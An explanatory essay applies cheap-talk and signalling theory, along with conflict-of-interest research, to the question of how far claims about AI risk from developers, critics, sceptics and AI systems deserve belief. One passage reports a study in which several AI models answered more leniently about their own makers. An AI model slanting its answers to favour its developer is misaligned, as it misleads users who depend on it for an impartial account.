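# Making AI risk claims credible when the claimant has a stake in the conclusion

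## Who makes AI risk claims, what they stand to gain, and how belief should respond

An AI risk claim is a statement about how likely an AI system, or AI development in general, is to cause serious harm. Legislators, investors and the public depend on such claims because they can rarely test an advanced model themselves. Most of the people who can test it work for the company that sells it, and the company's critics usually have a stake in the conclusion too. Economists have developed theories for situations in which one party knows something, another must act, and the two want different things. The textbook cases are product warranties and college degrees, but the theories apply to AI with little change.

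Most public claims about AI risk come from frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general AI models), critics and campaigners, sceptics who think the danger is overblown, and AI systems when users ask about it.

### What each claimant stands to gain

Frontier developers can profit both from reassuring people about AI and from alarming them. Reassurance is the more familiar case. Customers buy a product, and legislatures hold off on regulating it, when they think it is safe. Developers can also use money and jobs to support that message. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes large political donations and former policymakers going to work for AI companies.

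Companies can also benefit from raising alarm about AI. Alarm can advertise the power of their products, as Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, and it can lead to rules that only large incumbents can afford to follow. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and independent testing of models like their own. ABC News, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), pointed to possible motives in the midterm elections, the companies' coming stock-market listings and the chance to set their own safety rules. Anthropic replied that it had asked for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A company can have both stakes at the same time. Earlier that year, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while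 racing to IPO*, the two companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public within two weeks.

Critics and campaigners depend on donations, readers, votes and reputation. A charity that raises money to prevent a catastrophe will find fundraising harder if it announces that the catastrophe is unlikely. The essay *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* argues that professional incentives in philosophy also reward finding fault with AI. Critics can also gain from being lenient, since harsh criticism may lose them access to the companies or offend a donor. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates developers' safety practices, is Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic. It also acknowledges that SaferAI has published several downgrades, so the tie has hardly made its ratings lenient.

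Some sceptics own companies or shares that regulation would affect. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for calls to slow AI down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that an article urging that AI policy follow scientific evidence had seventeen authors, five of whom had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of Databricks and Together.ai. Other sceptics have only an audience to keep. Bode (2026), for example, opens *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* with a request for paid subscriptions. A sceptic can also gain from alarm, for instance if he invests in a firm that sells protection against AI attacks.

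An AI system's answers can favour its maker even though the system has no financial stake in the company. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models about 206 unflattering news stories and found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers more leniently, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such pattern.

### The terms

Suppose a developer has finished a model and a regulator must decide how long to hold it back for testing. The developer is the *sender*, the party who knows something and makes a claim. The regulator is the *receiver*, who hears the claim and must act. The sender's *stake* is anything it gains or loses depending on what the receiver believes, here the revenue from an earlier launch. *Bias*, written b, is the distance between the action the sender wants from the receiver and the action the receiver would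 choose if fully informed. If a fully informed regulator would wait six months and the developer wants two, b is four months. A stake does not always create a bias, because a developer that expected to pay the whole cost of any accident might want the same six months as the regulator.

*Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, that binds nobody, and that nobody can check, such as a chief executive's remark that a new model is safe. *Verifiable evidence* is information the sender can withhold but cannot fake, such as an outside laboratory's signed test report. A *costly signal* is an act that requires a sacrifice worth making for a sincere sender but not for an insincere one. One example is shelving a profitable model for fear of what it might do, since a developer that was only talking up the danger would rather keep the revenue.

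An *equilibrium* is a pattern of claims and responses in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. For example, it can be an equilibrium for every developer to promise safety and for the regulator to test every model regardless. An equilibrium is *separating* when senders with different knowledge or motives behave differently, as when developers with sound models invite outside testers and developers with unsound ones keep them out. It is *pooling* when they behave identically, as when both sorts of developer publish the same safety commitments. In a *babbling* equilibrium, claims carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Once a regulator stops reading assurances, developers have no reason to make their assurances match what they know, so the regulator is right to keep ignoring them.

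### How far a claim should move belief

A receiver can treat a claim as babbling, trust it fully, or give it some weight in between. She can set that weight using the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as likely the claim is to be made if it is true than if it is false. She multiplies her prior odds of the danger by this ratio to get her updated odds.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. A developer would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not, because warnings also bring the developer attention and perhaps friendly regulation. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so a warning raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, or a probability of about 14%. Counting cases gives the same answer: out of 1,000 such situations, 100 are dangerous and produce 90 warnings, while 900 are harmless and produce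 540, so 90 of the 630 warnings are true, or one in seven.

If the warning had come from someone with nothing to gain, who would raise a false alarm only one time in ten, the ratio would be 9 and her belief would rise to 50%. The developer's stake therefore removes most of the warning's force, but the warning still raises her belief from 10% to 14%. It would be no evidence at all only if the developer were equally likely to issue it whether or not the danger existed. The usual retort, that of course the company would say so, does not establish that. Everyone agrees that the company would warn of a real danger, but they disagree about how often it would warn if there were none.

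The same calculation applies to reassurance. Suppose a different developer, whose main stake is in sales, calls its model safe with probability 0.95 when the model is safe and 0.8 when it is dangerous. Its reassurance lowers a receiver's estimated probability of danger only from 10% to about 8.6%. If the developer instead issues a warning, which it does with probability 0.05 when the model is safe and 0.2 when it is dangerous, the estimate rises from 10% to about 31%. A claim against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than one in line with it. But the receiver has to know which claim serves the speaker's interest, and with frontier developers that is often unclear.

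One way to estimate the false-alarm rate is to look for people who make the same claim without the stake. Alexander (2026) does this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* to defend the companies' warnings. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half of whom put at least a 10% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He adds that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. The survey is separate evidence about the danger, although researchers may have their own reasons to think their field momentous. The leaders' earlier warnings make it less likely that they invented the claims for profit, but don't show whether the claims were right.

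### Liars and sincere but biased judges

Someone who raises a false alarm may know that there is no danger, or may believe in the danger after weighing the evidence with a bias toward finding it. Both are cases of *motivated assessment*, a conclusion shaped by the claimant's stake. False reassurance can arise in the same two ways. Karpf, a critic of the industry, grants in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that insiders who sound the alarm are sincere, but denies that their sincerity gives anyone else a reason to agree.

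Lying and sincere error look the same in the arithmetic above, which uses only probabilities, but they need different remedies. A fine for knowingly false statements deters liars, as does requiring a sacrifice that only a believer would make. Neither stops a claimant who is sincere but mistaken, because that person breaks no such rule and makes the sacrifice willingly. To catch the mistake, someone else has to check the claimant's judgement, or the claimant has to commit to a method before seeing the results.

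*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) bears on how common sincere bias is. It describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five accounting cases, chosen because the rules did not settle them. Half the auditors read that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The gap is modest, but it came from a line of text about an imaginary employer, and the auditors' profession forbids such influence.

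Their next experiment separated what people say from what they believe. Volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company, then privately told the experimenters what they thought it was worth. Agents earned a bonus if their valuation came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million, so lying to the experimenters could only cost them money. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% of the agents were.

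How the experimenters paid the agents made no significant difference to their bias. Agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, favoured their client about as much as agents on commission. This matters for AI because people often treat shares and salaries as the whole of a conflict of interest. A safety researcher who owns no stock in her employer, or an unpaid campaigner, is in much the same position as the flat-fee agent. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on negotiation and traces the bias to selective evaluation of information, in which each side gives more weight to the facts that help it.

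### How much sponsorship shifts published research

Valuing an imaginary company in a laboratory experiment is different from reporting scientific results under peer review. Medicine has the best measurements of how funding relates to reported results, because thousands of drug trials name their funders. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as the rest and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. They did as well as other studies on the standard checks of method and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors ignorant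 of who gets which treatment), so grading each study for quality would not have revealed the problem.

These comparisons leave the cause uncertain, since companies may pay for trials of drugs that they have good reason to think will work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same competitors but had different funders. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, and in one of the three with other funding. Across the data set, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Differences in dose, trial length or choice of patients did not explain this gap. Most of it arose because trials with results that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published.

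Selective publication weakens evidence even if every published trial is honestly reported. If a trial has a 0.6 probability of a favourable result when the drug works and 0.2 when it does not, a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 3. A sponsor that runs three independent trials and publishes only successes will have at least one to publish with probability 0.94 if the drug works and 0.49 if it does not, which reduces the ratio to 1.9.

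The effect does not appear everywhere. *The Influence of Industry Affiliation on Randomized Controlled Trials of Platelet-Rich Plasma*, which examined trials of an injection for arthritic knees, found no link between industry ties and conclusions. Most of the trials reported good or at least equal results, which may have left sponsors little room to make the conclusions more favorable.

Equivalent work on AI research has barely begun. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analyzed 49,811 papers from leading AI conferences and found that large technology companies had funded about 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022. Among industry-funded papers, 12% became highly cited, compared with 2% of papers with no declared funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed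 papers on language processing. Neither study tests whether funded papers reach conclusions more favorable to their funders, so nobody can yet give a figure like Cochrane's 1.34 for AI safety research.

The closest thing to such a test is a study of social media research, which several of the same companies fund. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% had authors with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but a tie was apparent from the paper itself in only 20%. Ties were unusually common in work on why users share misinformation and sparse in work on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. The study cannot show that money caused the difference, since companies may have sought out people who already preferred the first topic. Either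 way, a reader could check all the industry-tied papers, find no errors, and still learn more about the faults of users than about those of the product.

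## How much an interested party's unverifiable word can convey

A sceptic can inspect a published trial, but when a chief executive tells a legislative hearing that the next model is dangerous, or that it is not, the audience has only the statement and some idea of the speaker's motives. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a listener who cannot check an interested speaker's claims can still believe the speaker about rough categories but not about exact figures, and that the categories get rougher as the two parties' interests diverge.

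### The Crawford–Sobel model

Let r be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how severe a danger is, and so how strong a response it deserves. The sender knows r, but the receiver thinks every value equally likely. The sender sends a cheap-talk message, and the receiver then chooses a response a. She wants a to equal r, and her loss is (a − r)². The sender wants a response that is higher by b, so its loss is (a − r − b)². Both know b. A positive b describes a claimant biased towards alarm, such as a campaigner who wants somewhat stricter rules than the facts warrant.

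Suppose b is 0.1 and the receiver believes every report. A sender who knows that r is 0.4 will report 0.5 and get the response it wants. If the receiver learns to subtract 0.1 from each report, the sender will report 0.6. However the receiver translates exact reports into responses, the sender gains by reporting slightly more, so exact reporting is not an equilibrium even when b is tiny.

Rough categories avoid this problem because the sender can no longer shade its report slightly. It has to jump to the next category, and the jump may overshoot what it wants. Suppose the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains r. The receiver's best response is then the midpoint of that interval. For the arrangement to last, a sender whose r falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. If one interval runs from s to t and the next from t to u, the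 two responses are (s + t)/2 and (t + u)/2, and a sender at the boundary t wants t + b. It is indifferent when t + b lies halfway between the two responses:

t + b = ½ [(s + t)/2 + (t + u)/2]

Multiplying both sides by 4 and rearranging gives

u − t = (t − s) + 4b

so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. Senders below the boundary prefer the lower message and senders above it prefer the higher one, so nobody gains by switching.

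This rule limits the number of intervals. If the shortest has length ℓ, N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest possible N is ½(√(1 + 2/b) − 1), rounded up to a whole number.

With b = 0.1, two intervals are possible because 2 × 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.4, which is below the limit of 1. Three are not, because the same calculation gives 1.2. The shorter interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, so the sender has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A sender at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses. When b reaches 0.25, the shorter of two intervals would have zero length, so only babbling is possible.

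The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The typical error is the square root of the receiver's average squared error.

| Bias b | Messages | Boundaries | Receiver's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

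These figures are upper limits, since babbling is always an equilibrium too. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that both parties would choose the most informative equilibrium if they had to choose before the sender learned r. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem itself was correct.)

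The sender also loses by not being credible. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models in the sender's role, notes that a sender who revealed everything would lose only b². With b = 0.1, that loss is 0.01, compared with about 0.04 in the two-message equilibrium. An alarm-biased campaigner would therefore be better off if it could bind itself to report exactly what it knew.

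The model doesn't fix the wording of the messages. Dean (2017) observes in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that the names of football teams would do. An alarm-biased sender might say "catastrophic" whenever r is above 0.3, and a receiver who knew this habit would understand "above 0.3" and respond with 0.65. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) add in *Bayesian Bullshit* that no one in the theory is a liar, because lying requires words to have an agreed meaning. Strong language doesn't fool a receiver who knows the sender's habit, but she can't tell a risk of 0.35 from a risk of 0.95.

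### Which statements are precise

Because the intervals lengthen as r rises, an alarm-biased claimant is more precise when it says that risk is low. With b = 0.1, its reassurance places r in an interval of width 0.3, while its alarm places r in one of width 0.7. Dean works through the opposite case, where the sender wants a weaker response than the receiver does. There the intervals shrink as r rises, so the sender's warnings are more precise than its reassurances. A reassurance-biased developer with a bias of 0.1 can say "below 0.7" or "above 0.7", and the receiver responds with 0.35 or 0.85.

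The size of the bias matters only relative to the receiver's uncertainty. The developer in the earlier example wanted a testing delay four months too short. If the right delay could be anything from zero to 12 months, that bias is a third of the range, and the developer's word conveys nothing. If the right delay could be anything up to 40 months, the same bias is a tenth of the range, and the developer can credibly say whether the model needs more or less than 28 months of testing. The regulator would then wait 34 months if told "more" and 14 if told "less".

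### Senders who want the same response whatever the truth

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender wants a stronger response to a greater danger, but always a stronger one than the receiver would choose. Some claimants want the same response however great the danger is. A fundraiser whose donations rise with public fear may want as much alarm as possible, and a salesman on commission may want as little as possible. When the only question is how dangerous something is, such a sender can convey nothing. If "grave" produced more alarm than "mild", the fundraiser would always say "grave", so the receiver would ignore the word.

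It is unclear which description fits a frontier developer. Its executives would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, so what they want others to believe depends partly on what is true. A spokesman whose only job is to defeat a bill is closer to the fundraiser.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, found that even a sender with a stake in the conclusion, whose claims can't be verified, can convey information by comparing two or more questions. For example, a campaigner might want as much alarm as possible about both AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI-assisted bioweapons, and care equally about the two. If he says cyberattacks are the greater danger, a receiver who started with an estimate of 1/2 for each will move to 2/3 for cyberattacks and 1/3 for bioweapons. If he says the reverse, she will move the other way. Total alarm is the same in both cases, so he has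 no reason to misreport the ranking.

Comparison still conveys information when the sender cares more about one question than the other. Chakraborty and Harbaugh imagine a news network that can exaggerate two scandals, A and B, and gains four times as much from alarm about A. Viewers know this, and they start with an estimate of 0.5 for each scandal's seriousness. If the network plays up A, they raise A's estimate to only about 0.56 and lower B's to 0.26. If it plays up B, they raise B's to 0.74 and lower A's only to 0.44. Four times A's estimate plus B's is 2.5 in both cases, so the network has nothing to gain by misleading them.

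With more questions, a sender whose gain is a weighted sum of the receiver's estimates can reveal almost everything except that sum. That exception is serious for AI risk, because a campaigner may help a legislature decide which dangers deserve attention first without helping it judge how much danger there is overall, which it must do before deciding whether to act.

*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) describes another way an interested party's unverifiable word can convey information. A lawmaker can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. She will pass a reform only if she is at least 75% sure that it is good. A think tank knows which one is good, but it values reform 2 at two points, reform 1 at one point and inaction at zero, whichever is good. If the lawmaker trusted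 the think tank completely, it would always recommend reform 2.

In equilibrium, the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is the good one and a third of the time when it is not, so its recommendation of reform 2 is right 75% of the time. The lawmaker is indifferent at that level and follows the advice half the time, which gives the think tank an average of one point. It also gets one point for recommending reform 1, which she always accepts, so it has no reason to change what it says. Lipnowski and Ravid describe this as gaining credibility by degrading self-serving information. The method works only if there is a second outcome that the sender likes, so it does not help a developer that only wants the shortest possible delay.

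### How people play the game

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students at UCLA play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game for money. A computer picked a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who sent a message about it to the receiver. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice was d above it. No pair met twice, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

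Senders revealed less as the conflict of interest grew, as the theory predicts, but they still revealed more than it predicts. In theory, the correlation between secret numbers and messages should have been at most 0.75 when d, the size of the conflict, was 1.2, at most 0.5 when d was 2, and 0 when d was 4. The actual correlations were 0.90, 0.73 and 0.39. When d was 4, the only equilibrium was babbling, in which messages carry no information, and senders chose "9" in 332 of 580 messages. Even so, the secret number averaged 6.0 when the message was "9" and 2.9 when it was "1".

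Receivers noticed the exaggeration but did not correct for it enough. After a "5", the secret number averaged 3.3, but receivers chose 4.3 on average. After a "9", they chose 6.6. When d was 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always picked 5 could expect 71.6 points a round. Actual receivers averaged 65.8, so they did worse than if they had heard nothing, even though the messages contained information. Senders gained from this, averaging 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5. In a session of 31 rounds, neither side moved closer to the predictions.

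Cai and Wang explain the pattern as a result of players using different strategies. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they heard. More calculating senders named the number they wanted the receiver to choose, and more calculating receivers subtracted d from the number they heard. When a sender and receiver of this more calculating kind meet, the receiver recovers the secret number exactly, which cannot happen in equilibrium.

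Students playing for a few dollars are poor stand-ins for lobbyists, who have more practice and more to gain. Still, these results count against treating every interested claim about AI as babbling, since some interested people tell the truth even when theory predicts they won't. They also suggest that listeners probably make too little allowance for a speaker's motives, even when they think they have made enough.

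### Declaring a conflict of interest

Crawford and Sobel assume that the receiver knows the speaker's bias, b. In practice she often doesn't, and the usual remedy is to require the speaker to disclose any conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this remedy in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, using jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value to estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away and were paid for accuracy. Some advisers were also paid when the estimators were accurate, while the others were paid more when the estimators guessed too high. In half of the cases with this conflict of interest, a note under the advice disclosed it to the estimator. Cain gives the full results in a dissertation of the same title.

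| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, not declared | Paid for high estimates, declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Declaring the conflict raised the average advice by $4.00, but the gap between advice and estimate grew by only about $2.50. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more to offset the discounting they expect, and because they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

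The experiment has weaknesses. The fall in estimators' earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. When advisers declared the conflict, the average estimate was almost exactly right, although individual estimates were more scattered and less accurate. Cain therefore reports another experiment, in which 261 people did a more familiar task, estimating the sale prices of local houses. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,500 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested $236,137 when they did not declare the conflict and $255,394 when they had to declare it in their own handwriting.

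Disclosing an interest can also make people more willing to follow advice they distrust. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *The Burden of Disclosure* reports six experiments in which people could trust an adviser less after a disclosure and yet feel more pressure to comply, because they now knew that refusing would deny the adviser a benefit. That pressure probably matters more in a doctor's office than it does for someone reading a company's report on its own model.

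Some experiments find no harm from disclosure. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* reports no sign that advisers felt licensed to mislead, and finds that advisers did not expect disclosure to change the listener's behaviour much. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three sets of experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. They argue that it worked because the experiments made deliberate lying unrealistically easy to identify. In one, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and listeners later saw when advice had fallen outside it. In another, listeners could punish bad advisers with certainty.

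Cain and Banker have a stake in this dispute because the studies they criticise challenge Cain's own work, but their distinction is useful for AI. If a developer misreports a test score, someone may later rerun the test and find the error. But if its chief scientist puts the chance of losing control of AI at 2% when a neutral expert would say 10%, no result in the near future will expose the difference, and he may sincerely believe his figure. Readers who learn that he owns shares can tell that they should adjust his estimate upward, but not by how much.

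### How well the model fits AI risk

The model assumes that both sides begin with the same view of how likely each level of danger is, but people who argue about AI do not. *Ambiguous Cheap Talk* (2022) relaxes this assumption by making the receiver unsure of the starting probabilities, and finds that the sender's messages still take the form of intervals. The maximum number of intervals depends on which levels of danger the receiver thinks possible. Suppose a sceptic is certain that r is below 0.2. If the sender's bias is 0.1, a second interval would have to be at least 0.4 longer than the one below it, but her whole range is only 0.2 long. The sender's warning therefore conveys nothing to her, although it would inform an open-minded listener who knew as much about the sender's motives.

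The receiver may also not know the bias. With frontier developers she may be unsure even of its direction, since either alarm or reassurance can benefit them. This uncertainty can make a developer's word more informative. Suppose she thinks a developer equally likely to want a response 0.25 too high or 0.25 too low. If she knew the direction, she could learn nothing from the developer's word. Because she doesn't, she can still learn something from a message of "high" or "low". An alarm-biased developer says "high" whenever r is above 0.25, and a reassurance-biased one only when r is above 0.75. She responds to "high" with about 0.69 and to "low" with about 0.31, and her typical error falls from 0.29 to 0.22. Declaring the stake would destroy this information even if everyone were perfectly rational. The benefit disappears once the bias reaches 0.5 in either direction, because each kind of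 developer then sends the same message regardless of what it knows.

Hidden motives do more harm in other settings. *Truth and Deception* (2026) studies senders who lose something by misreporting and whose stake the audience cannot see. The unknown stake adds noise to their reports, and the noise matters more when the audience reacts more strongly. A warning that could move share prices or legislation is therefore harder to interpret than the same warning in an obscure journal. Comparative statements may also lose credibility. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that such statements stay credible when the sender has fewer possible motives than there are questions at issue. But *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) cites a result by Diehl and Kuzmics that no informative comparison is possible under a more general kind of uncertainty about what the sender wants.

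Sincere bias falls outside the model because the speaker is not choosing messages strategically. If a safety researcher honestly reports an estimate that her loyalties have pushed 0.1 too low, anyone who knew the size of the error could add it back and recover the exact figure. In practice nobody knows the size, and it differs from person to person. Asking the researcher would not help much, since the agents in the company-valuation experiment described earlier could not detect most of their own bias.

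Finally, the sender may not know the answer. Developers know how their models scored on tests, but nobody has measured the probability that future systems will escape human control. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) analyses a sender that must spend resources to learn the truth and whose research the receiver cannot observe. In every equilibrium, the sender passes on everything it has learned, because it would not have spent resources on information it planned to withhold. It may still have learned very little. A developer has less reason to produce detailed findings if nobody would believe them, although real developers also test their models for engineering reasons that the theory leaves out.

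The possibility that a sender is ignorant weakens its alarms more than its reassurances. Suppose the alarm-biased sender with b = 0.1 has an even chance of knowing nothing about r. An ignorant sender's best guess is 0.5, so it wants a response of 0.6 and says "high". Informed senders now say "low" only when r is below about 0.23. The receiver responds to "low" with 0.12 and to "high" with 0.55, barely above the 0.5 she would have chosen without any message. A campaigner who raises a general alarm may therefore know nothing about the risk, but when he calls a particular risk small, the receiver can infer that he has looked into it.

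## The same warning heard by investors, regulators and rivals

Crawford and Sobel analyze a sender who speaks to one receiver. When a developer says publicly that its model is dangerous, investors, regulators and rival developers all hear it, and each may respond in a way that helps or hurts the company. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that adding a second listener can lend credibility to a statement that neither listener would have believed alone, but can also destroy the credibility of a statement that one of them would have believed.

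### One statement to two audiences

In Farrell and Gibbons' model, the sender knows which of two things is true, and each audience chooses between two responses. The statement is cheap talk, so the sender cares only about how the audiences respond.

Suppose a developer knows whether its new model is dangerous and can warn that it is. Investors take danger as a sign of power, so they put in more money if they believe the warning. That money is worth 5 to the company if the model is powerful and 2 if it is not, since a company with an ordinary model has fewer ways to use the money. Regulators who believe the warning impose tests and delays that cost the company 3 in either case.

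In private, the company would always tell investors there is danger and always tell regulators there is none, so neither audience would have reason to believe it. In public, it must give both the same answer. A true warning gains it 5 from investors and loses it 3 from regulators, for a net of 5 − 3 = 2, while a false warning nets 2 − 3 = −1. The company therefore warns only when the danger is real, and both audiences can believe its public statement, whether it reports danger or denies it. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. The company can't undo the warning by privately telling regulators that it exaggerated, because it would tell them that even if the warning were true.

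Let v be what the sender gains from one audience when that audience believes the truth rather than the opposite, and let w be the same for the other audience. Their values are v₁ and w₁ if the danger is real, and v₂ and w₂ if it is not. Private talk with the first audience is credible if v₁ and v₂ are both at least zero, and private talk with the second is credible if w₁ and w₂ are. Public talk needs only v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0. In the example, v₁ is 5 and w₁ is −3. If there is no danger, telling the truth forgoes 2 from investors and saves 3 in regulation, so v₂ is −2 and w₂ is 3. The sums are 2 and 1, so public talk is credible even though private talk with either audience is not.

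Small changes to these numbers destroy the warning's credibility.

| Situation | Investors pay (true / false) | Regulation costs | Net gain from warning (true / false) | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 / 2 | 3 | 2 / −1 | Warns only if the danger is real |
| Investors reward hype more | 5 / 4 | 3 | 2 / 1 | Always warns |
| Regulation is light | 5 / 2 | 1 | 4 / 1 | Always warns |
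| Regulation is severe | 5 / 2 | 6 | −1 / −4 | Never warns |
| Regulation hurts competitors more | 5 / 2 | −1 (a gain) | 6 / 3 | Always warns |

With these investors, the warning is credible only if the company's expected cost from regulation is between 2 and 5. If regulation would cost 3 but the government has only a one-in-three chance of acting, the expected cost is 1, and the company will warn whether or not the risk is real. A government known for ignoring warnings therefore lowers the expected cost of warning, which gives investors a reason to ignore warnings too.

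### When one audience rescues or ruins another

Speaking publicly can make a sender honest with two audiences when it would be honest with only one of them in private. This is called *one-sided discipline*. Suppose a developer shares the cost of any accident at a hospital using its model. It wants the hospital to avoid a dangerous model and use a safe one, and it values each outcome at 4. In private, the hospital can believe the developer but the regulator can't, because a reputation for danger still lowers the developer's payoff by 3. If the developer speaks publicly about a dangerous model, honesty gains it 4 from the hospital and loses it 3 from the regulator, so it tells the truth and the regulator can believe it too.

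If regulation costs 6 instead, the developer loses 2 overall by being honest about a dangerous model. It would then publicly call every model safe, and even the hospital would learn nothing from the statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion*, and give the example of a job reference, which may be less honest if the candidate will read it. A rule requiring all safety discussions to be public could therefore stop a company from sharing information that it would have given a customer or an official in confidence.

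When there are only two possible truths, a sender that would be honest with each of two audiences in private will also be honest with both in public. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) shows that this can fail with three possible truths. In some cases, the sender can inform its audiences in private but cannot say anything credible in public.

A company may also prefer that nobody learns anything. Suppose investors pay if they think there is at least a 20% chance that the model is dangerously powerful, regulators act only above 60%, and both initially put the chance at 40%. If the company stays vague, investors pay and regulators don't act. Its payoff is then 5 if the model is dangerous and 2 if it is not, compared with 2 and 0 if it had made honest public statements. Farrell and Gibbons expect a speaker in this position to refuse to speak in public, though it may still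 make meaningless statements in private.

Battaglini and Makarov tested a version of the game in the laboratory in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* and found that adding an audience changed communication between a sender and a receiver. Senders also conveyed more information when the theory allowed an honest equilibrium than when it allowed only babbling.

### Are the warnings marketing?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it deliberately. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slower pace. He warned that within six to twelve months AI models might be able to take over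 the entire internet, according to Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*

Critics saw the warning as a sales pitch. Serazio remarks that an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some office email. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that tales of rogue AI win press coverage and impress potential investors, and that the companies' effect on the environment is the greater threat. Jones (2026) uses "criti-hype" in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* to mean exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. He adds that the public may come to suspect companies of hiding everyday harms, such as copyright theft and bias, or of seeking rules that raise their rivals' costs.

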